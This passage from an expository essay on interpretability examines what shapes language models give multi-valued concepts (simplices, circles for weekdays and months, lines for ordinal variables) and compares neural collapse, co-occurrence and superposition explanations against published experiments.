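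The theory's main weakness is its treatment of contexts. A passage of several hundred words almost never occurs twice, so in a real corpus nearly every long context has exactly one observed continuation. No two words then share such a context, and the theory gives no reason for "dog" to be closer to "cat" than to an equally common word such as "car". Real networks can learn the similarity because they give similar vectors to similar passages, but the theory leaves this out by assuming that context vectors are unrestricted. In synthetic experiments that *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* cites, a geometry based on meaning appeared during training and later collapsed into symmetry, which is what we would expect if the network eventually learned to treat every context separately. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also leave open the case where there are fewer dimensions than words, as there usually are in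 large models.

### Which words occur near each other

Nava and Wyart start from how often two words appear near each other, so their account doesn't need repeated contexts. If Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of two words, and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which they occur together in a short window of text, they measure the association by

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

M is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they do so three times as often. On average, M falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in the WordNet tree. Nava and Wyart fit this average with 1.967 e^(−1.235 d), where d is the number of steps.

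Word2vec, a simple method from 2013 that learns word vectors by predicting nearby words, connects M to geometry. Earlier work showed that the strongest patterns in the table of M values determine these vectors. In the ideal case, the dot product of two vectors equals M, so the fitted curve predicts the cosines. The predicted cosine is 0.29 for a word and its parent, which are one step apart, 0.08 for siblings, and 0.007 for words four steps apart.

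The model also predicts regular simplices. If a category has b children with identical subtrees below them, the children are interchangeable in the model. Nava and Wyart prove that the b − 1 independent contrasts between the children then have equal strength. The children's vectors are therefore equally far apart, forming an equilateral triangle for three children or a regular tetrahedron for four. Real simplices should be somewhat distorted, because real trees are less regular and the curve describes only an average over many pairs of words.

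Nava and Wyart tested the predictions on simple word embeddings, which they computed directly from the co-occurrence table using its 2,048 strongest patterns. Like Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors, these embeddings matched the predicted order of splits far better than shuffled ones did, for trees under "organism", "cognition" and many other words.

A table of counts produces this hierarchical geometry without a transformer, so finding it in a language model is poor evidence of a special mechanism for categories. A transformer must still determine from the text whether the context vector should favour mammals or birds. Nava and Wyart haven't derived what a transformer learns during training. They show only that its unembedding vectors resemble those from the table.

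The quantitative tests used only binary trees, in which every category has two children. The tests support the predicted order of the splits, but they can't show whether three siblings form an equilateral triangle.

Co-occurrence may also explain less about the inner layers, where a word's vector depends on its context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* compares 23 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Similarities between words agreed across models, but this agreement broke down when the researchers scrambled the context. They argue that co-occurrence statistics can't fully account for the agreement. Agreement between separately trained models still suggests that the geometry comes largely from the text rather than the details of one network.

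The experiments also suggest that a category may not have a fixed vertex inside the network. The researchers placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and then in prompts about topics such as the words' conceptual category or sensory properties. Each word's representation moved in its own direction, and the strongest common direction accounted for only 7–15% of the variation in these movements. A vertex computed as the average of a category's words could therefore move from one prompt to another and change the shape of its polytope, although the study did not measure polytopes.

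### Features that compete for dimensions

Polytopes also appear in toy models that store more features than they have dimensions, a situation called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. One experiment compressed 400 independent, equally important features, each rarely active, into 30 dimensions.

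The features formed small groups, with different groups perpendicular to one another. Each group was a pair of opposite vectors, a triangle, a tetrahedron or a pentagon. A triangle stores three features in two dimensions, or ⅔ of a dimension per feature, and a tetrahedron stores four in three dimensions, or ¾ per feature. The simplex is the mildest form of superposition because it loses only one direction, the one along which all the features are equally active. Rare features almost never occur in that combination, so losing that direction adds little error.

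The toy polytopes resemble the shapes that Park and colleagues propose, but their corners are independent features rather than values of one category. The features needn't be related, so a tetrahedron could have corners for French, baseball, legal language and cats. Two such features can also be active at once, unlike two values of a category. The toy polytopes form only when the model has fewer dimensions than features. With enough dimensions, each feature would get its own perpendicular direction and there would be no superposition, but the vectors for mammal, bird and fish would still be the corners of a triangle.

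The two ideas could both apply to features that tend to exclude each other. In the toy models, such features tended to share a group and point away from each other. That could put the features for mammal, bird and fish at the corners of a triangle centred on the origin. But whether they exclude each other depends on how much text we consider. The next word can't name both a mammal and a bird, but a page that mentions a mammal is more likely than average to mention a bird too.

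Feature frequency also affects the shapes in toy models. Elhage and colleagues stored five features in two dimensions, where they formed a regular pentagon, and then changed how often one feature was active. When it was more common, the other features moved away from it, and when it was rarer, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the other four formed two pairs of opposite vectors, and the network no longer stored the rare feature.

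Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, repeated this kind of experiment with the correlations of real text. They divided Wikipedia text into chunks, recorded which of 10,000 common words each contained, and trained a small network to compress and reconstruct these lists. Overlap between vectors is noise that the network must filter out when features are independent, but it can help when they are correlated. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar vectors, the presence of one is evidence for the other. For 81% of the chunks containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better when it was given the surrounding words too than when it was given "Beatles" alone.

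Overlap also allows smaller weights. Filtering out noise requires a vector of length about one for every stored word, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of words. If the network keeps only the main patterns of correlation, the squared weights can add up to only the number of dimensions. Weight decay favours the solution with smaller weights.

With 200 dimensions (50 words per dimension), related words formed clusters. With 800 (12.5 words per dimension), the clusters were weaker, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Gemma-2B has about 125 tokens per dimension, so it is more compressed than either network, although the comparison is loose because a language model predicts one token instead of reconstructing a list. Superposition with correlated features thus leads to a geometry much like that of the co-occurrence account, and the shortage of dimensions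 affects how strongly the word statistics appear in it.

### Different lengths and angles

To compare the explanations, we have to measure angles from the average of the whole vocabulary. If we measured from the centre of an equilateral triangle instead, the cosine between any two corners would be −1/2, whatever produced the triangle.

| Explanation | Cosine between siblings | Sides of the simplex |
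|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse of all tokens | Almost 0 | Equal |
| Soft labels | Higher if they can follow the same contexts | Shorter between interchangeable words |
| Co-occurrence in a symmetric tree | Positive | Equal among siblings, longer between branches |
| Superposition of independent features | 0 or negative | Equal if the features are equally common |
| Superposition of correlated features | Positive if they occur together | Shorter between words that occur together |

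The cosines between sibling categories in Gemma-2B are clearly positive, which is evidence against complete neural collapse and against superposition of independent features. The distances between related languages depend on how similar the languages are, which is evidence against equal sides. These distances fit the soft-label and correlated-feature accounts more naturally than they fit a perfectly symmetric tree.

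Words that are interchangeable but rarely occur together could help distinguish between the remaining explanations. "Lorry" and "truck" can follow many of the same contexts, but British writers tend to use one and American writers the other. The soft-label theory predicts a short side between them, while direct co-occurrence predicts a longer one. The predictions would differ less for vectors built from only the strongest co-occurrence patterns, because words with the same neighbours become similar in those vectors too.

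For whole categories, the side lengths also depend on the number of words in each category, because whitening puts the vertices of smaller categories farther out. A test of whether mammals are closer to birds than to fish should therefore use word lists of equal size.

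## Which multi-valued concepts have a different shape?

Mammal, bird and fish have no natural order, so we might reasonably guess they are about equally far apart. In many other categories, the values have an order, or some are more alike than others. For example, Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, levels of indentation count upwards, and Dutch resembles German more than it resembles Swedish.

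Almost any seven points in a high-dimensional space form a simplex, so the seven days of the week will too. It is more useful to ask how far apart the values are and how many dimensions contain most of the variation between them.

### Telling a simplex from a circle

Suppose we have one vector for each of seven values. We subtract their average from each one and write the dot products between all the resulting vectors in a table, called the centred Gram matrix. Each of its eigenvalues is the amount of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one principal direction. If every vector has length one after centring, the eigenvalues add up to 7.

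In a regular simplex, any two of these vectors have a dot product of −1/6. The matrix therefore multiplies any list of weights that sums to zero by 1 + 1/6, which gives six eigenvalues of 7/6. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle span only two dimensions and have two eigenvalues of 3.5. The table also includes a line, scaled so that its eigenvalues have the same sum. The effective number of dimensions is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares.

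| Seven values | Non-zero eigenvalues | Largest distance divided by smallest | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular simplex | Six of 7/6 | 1 | 6 |
| Evenly spaced circle | Two of 3.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Evenly spaced line | One of 7 | 6 | 1 |

Measured points never lie exactly in a plane. A figure with two eigenvalues of 3.3 and four of 0.1 is a six-dimensional simplex by definition, but 94% of its variance lies in a plane, and it can be treated as a circle for most purposes.

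### Weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles inside language models. They took the features of sparse autoencoders, grouped those with similar directions, and rebuilt the model's internal states from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and other groups did the same for the months and the years of the twentieth century. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the features were active, so the whole figure is closer to a cone.

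Seven points can follow one another around a circle in 360 different orders, so the calendar order is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Engels and colleagues wanted features that can't be split into simpler ones, and they give the simplex as an example of a feature that can. They call a feature reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. They test for the second case by finding the largest share of points that lie on one flat slice. For a regular simplex with seven equally common values, that share is six out of seven, or 86%. For seven points on a circle, it is only two out of seven, or 29%, because a line can pass through at most two of them. Strictly speaking, seven separate points on a circle are therefore reducible too, but much less so than a simplex.

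Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" tested whether models use the weekday and month circles. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have the shape without being able to do the arithmetic.

In Mistral and Llama, they then replaced the state's position on the circle with that of another day or month. They set the rest of the state to its average over all the prompts, so that the model could not use it to recover the original day or month. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state did. When they moved the state to other points in the plane, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

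This is good evidence that the plane contains information the model uses. It is weaker evidence that the shape in the plane is a circle, because the linear probe that located the plane was trained to place the days evenly around a circle. A linear map can send the corners of a simplex to any points we choose, including the corners of a heptagon. The plots of principal components are better evidence of the shape, since principal component analysis doesn't use the order of the days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) also cites a study in which a model represented cyclic concepts in a circle but did not use the circle for the computation.

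### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A circle suggests a continuous variable, with Monday evening somewhere between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea in more detail, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found seven separate states. Clock times shifted the weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). Moving it equally far along a direction outside the circle, computed from late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time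 of day almost entirely outside the plane of the weekdays.

They also looked for mixtures, using sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". If the weekdays formed a belief simplex, an even split between two days would lie halfway between their corners. For days two apart, that point is at 62% of the corners' distance from the centre and one day's angle from each corner. In the experiment, the distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius, which is 77% of its starting value, and the angle stayed close to one of the two days. This doesn't fit a belief simplex, but the test isn't decisive, because a flight that sometimes leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday differs from a flight whose day is unknown.

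In ordinary web text, the positions of the same weekday were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each passage with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23 times the radius, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The context had mostly moved all seven days together, without rotating the circle. The circle is more stable than one would expect from the earlier experiments with about 1,000 words, in which each word moved in its own direction when the prompt changed.

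Each weekday therefore has its own point, as in the polytope proposal, but days that are closer together in the week have closer points. These circles are also in the inner layers, which Park and colleagues' theory does not cover.

### Why the calendar produces a circle

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain the circle by how often words occur together. They use the same measure of association, M, as Nava and Wyart. For months, M depends mostly on how far apart the two months are, so January and February are about as strongly associated as November and December.

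Let C(d) be the association between values d steps apart on a cycle of k values. The centred table of associations then has the eigenvalues

λₙ = Σ C(d) cos(2πnd/k), where d runs from 0 to k − 1.

Each n from 1 up to just below k/2 gives a pair of directions in which the word vectors trace a circle n times as d goes once around the cycle. For months, n = 1 gives the familiar circle. For n = 2, the months go around twice, so January and July share a position.

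The regular simplex is a special case of this formula. If every pair of different values is equally strongly associated, C(d) equals a constant c for every d except 0. The cosines for d from 1 to k − 1 add up to −1, so every λₙ equals C(0) − c, and these equal eigenvalues make the figure a regular simplex. If the association weakens with distance, the slow waves get larger eigenvalues than the fast ones, and the figure flattens towards a circle. A category's shape can therefore lie anywhere between a regular simplex and a circle.

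The months have a shape between a flat circle and a regular simplex. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) computed the eigenvalues for the months from 17 million words of Wikipedia. The first four were 2.17, 1.59, 0.88 and 0.76. The first two belong to the n = 1 circle and the next two to the n = 2 circle, so the second circle has 44% as much variance as the first. It would have none in a flat circle and as much as the first in a regular simplex. Karkada and colleagues find that the association falls off roughly exponentially with distance. For this kind of decay, their formula implies that the first circle has at most about 61% of the variance when there are many values.

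The circle doesn't depend on months appearing near each other. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all associations between months, word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in the right order around a circle. Other seasonal words carry the same information, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". Gemma 2 2B's internal states formed a similar circle.

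Other relations between values produce other shapes. Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve, with kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. Storan and colleagues extend the theory to any symmetry of the associations. In Bach's chorales, the 24 major and minor chords form two interleaved circles. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, 188 stars and constellations lie roughly on a sphere, arranged as they are in the sky.

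Storan and colleagues describe Park and colleagues' categories as a complementary kind of structure, but Storan's theorem covers a category whose values are all interchangeable. If any reordering of the values leaves their associations unchanged, the values form a regular simplex, which agrees with Nava and Wyart's result for identical subtrees. Strictly, the theory covers only word vectors computed from co-occurrence, and Storan and colleagues say that many families of words will not have this symmetry.

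### Ordered values

An ordered variable such as depth or size could lie along a line. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied such variables in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the internal states for each value and counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance between the averages. The table compares their results with the number a regular simplex would need.

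| Variable | Number of values | Components for a regular simplex | Components measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Column of a table | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Indentation of Python code | 6 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Row of a table | 15 | 13 | 1–4 |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | 9 | 8 | 4–5 |

None of these variables comes close to a regular simplex. The results for brackets and columns are from the middle and later layers. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, indentation also collapsed to a single component.

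One large component can come from a single outlying value as well as from values that form an ordered line. In Gemma-2-2B, the average for bracket depth 0 pointed in its own direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. If ten values sit at one point and the eleventh is far away, one component contains all the variance, but it only separates "no brackets" from "some brackets". A probe for bracket depth was right only 53–57% of the time on new tokens, after reaching at least 99% on its training data.

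The averages for numbers showed no clear order in the leading components, so they form neither a line nor a regular simplex.

Bassi and Tomar also replaced a state's coordinates along the three leading components with those from a token with a different value. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, this reduced a probe's accuracy from 93% to 43%, while doing the same along three random directions had almost no effect. The information is therefore concentrated in a few dimensions. They didn't test whether the change affects the text the model writes.

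### Values that resemble one another

Languages have no single order, but some pairs are more alike than others. In the triangles and tetrahedra that Marinov and colleagues plotted for Germanic languages, similar languages are closer together. These unequal distances are more informative than the shapes, but the study reports no random or shuffled control for them.

A shuffled control would matter here because related languages share words, such as "hand" in English, Dutch and Swedish. If two lists of random vectors share a fifth of their members, the distance between their averages is about 11% shorter (a factor of √0.8) than if they shared none. Shared spellings could therefore make Dutch and German look close even if the model represented no similarity between the languages. Marinov and colleagues also found that directions involving German overlap with directions for capitalisation, probably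 because German capitalises all nouns. Removing shared words from the lists and repeating the measurement with shuffled vectors would show how much of the pattern remains.

### Robins, penguins and words with two meanings

Members of the same value can also differ from one another. An exact vector for birds would give every bird the same projection, but people consider some birds better examples than others. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people considered the robin the best example of a bird and the penguin the worst, with the raven and the parrot in between, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024).

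Rosch and Mervis thought that typical members of a category share many properties with its other members and few with other categories. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) gives the example of the chicken, a common bird that people find atypical because it can't fly and is raised for slaughter. If a language model's vectors reflected this, the scatter around a vertex would depend on how typical each member is. "Penguin" would have a lower projection than "robin" on the bird vector, and perhaps a higher one on the fish vector.

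*Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) found in two tests that language models' predictions are modestly sensitive to typicality. The first tested whether models assign a higher probability to "a robin is a bird" than to the same sentence about a less typical bird. The second tested how readily they extend a made-up ability from robins to all birds. However, both tests measure the probabilities of sentences rather than the positions of vectors.

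Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, projected 360 words onto 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, in the middle layers of two Llama models. They compared the words' positions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans and found correlations from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. Models can therefore give words graded positions that correlate with human judgments. But softness is a matter of degree, so this doesn't settle whether models also grade membership of a category such as birds.

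None of these studies projected robins and penguins onto a vertex vector for "bird" estimated by Park and colleagues' method. One could estimate this vector from some of the birds, project the others onto it, and correlate the projections with Rosch's typicality ratings. The comparison should allow for word frequency and for the words' other meanings. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) points out that people probably don't consider every sense of a word when they judge how typical it is, whereas a single vector per word combines all of them.

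The month of May shows how much a word's second meaning can distort a concept's shape. In the Wikipedia text that Storan and colleagues used, "may" occurs 19,115 times, about six times as often as the other months, and mostly as a verb. When they kept only the 3,129 occurrences next to a number or another month, the average cosine between the months' measured and predicted positions rose from 0.90 to 0.96. The text was in lower case, so the problem should be smaller in a model that has separate tokens for "May" and "may". Inside Gemma 2 2B, context that makes the meaning clear also helps, and the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

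Some words belong to two categories without having two meanings. A dog is both a mammal and a pet, a whale is only a mammal, a goldfish is only a pet, and a car is neither. If the attributes "mammal" and "pet" have exact vectors, each word's projection onto the plane of those vectors depends only on which attributes it has. The four words then project to the corners of a parallelogram, because the step from "car" to "whale" is the same as the step from "goldfish" to "dog". Two overlapping attributes therefore give a parallelogram, whereas four exclusive values with exact vectors would give a tetrahedron.

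### Choosing between the shapes

The following procedure distinguishes a regular simplex, a circle, a line and a graded cluster.

1. Choose values that exclude one another, and collect equally many examples of each. Leave out ambiguous words and words that belong to two values, and set some examples aside for testing.
2. Estimate each value's average twice, from two separate halves of the remaining examples, and use only dot products between different halves. With a single average, random scatter adds about the same amount to every non-zero eigenvalue, which makes any shape look more like a regular simplex.
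3. Compare the eigenvalues and distances with those of the regular simplex, the circle and the line. Repeat the calculation with shuffled vectors to see what the word lists produce by themselves.
4. If one or two eigenvalues dominate, check whether the true order fits better than other orders. On a circle, the first and last values are neighbours. On a line or an open curve, they are far apart. Repeat the check without any value that lies far from the rest, such as bracket depth 0. If the distances follow similarity but no order fits, as may be the case for languages, the figure is an irregular simplex.
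5. Project the test examples. If they gather tightly around their own value's point, the values are discrete. If they spread out in a way that follows human ratings of typicality, the value is a graded cluster, whatever shape the averages form.
6. Move the model's state from one value towards another in small steps. If the output changes suddenly partway, as it did for weekdays when Gupta and colleagues intervened in an early layer, the line or circle describes how the values are arranged, but the points between them don't stand for intermediate values.
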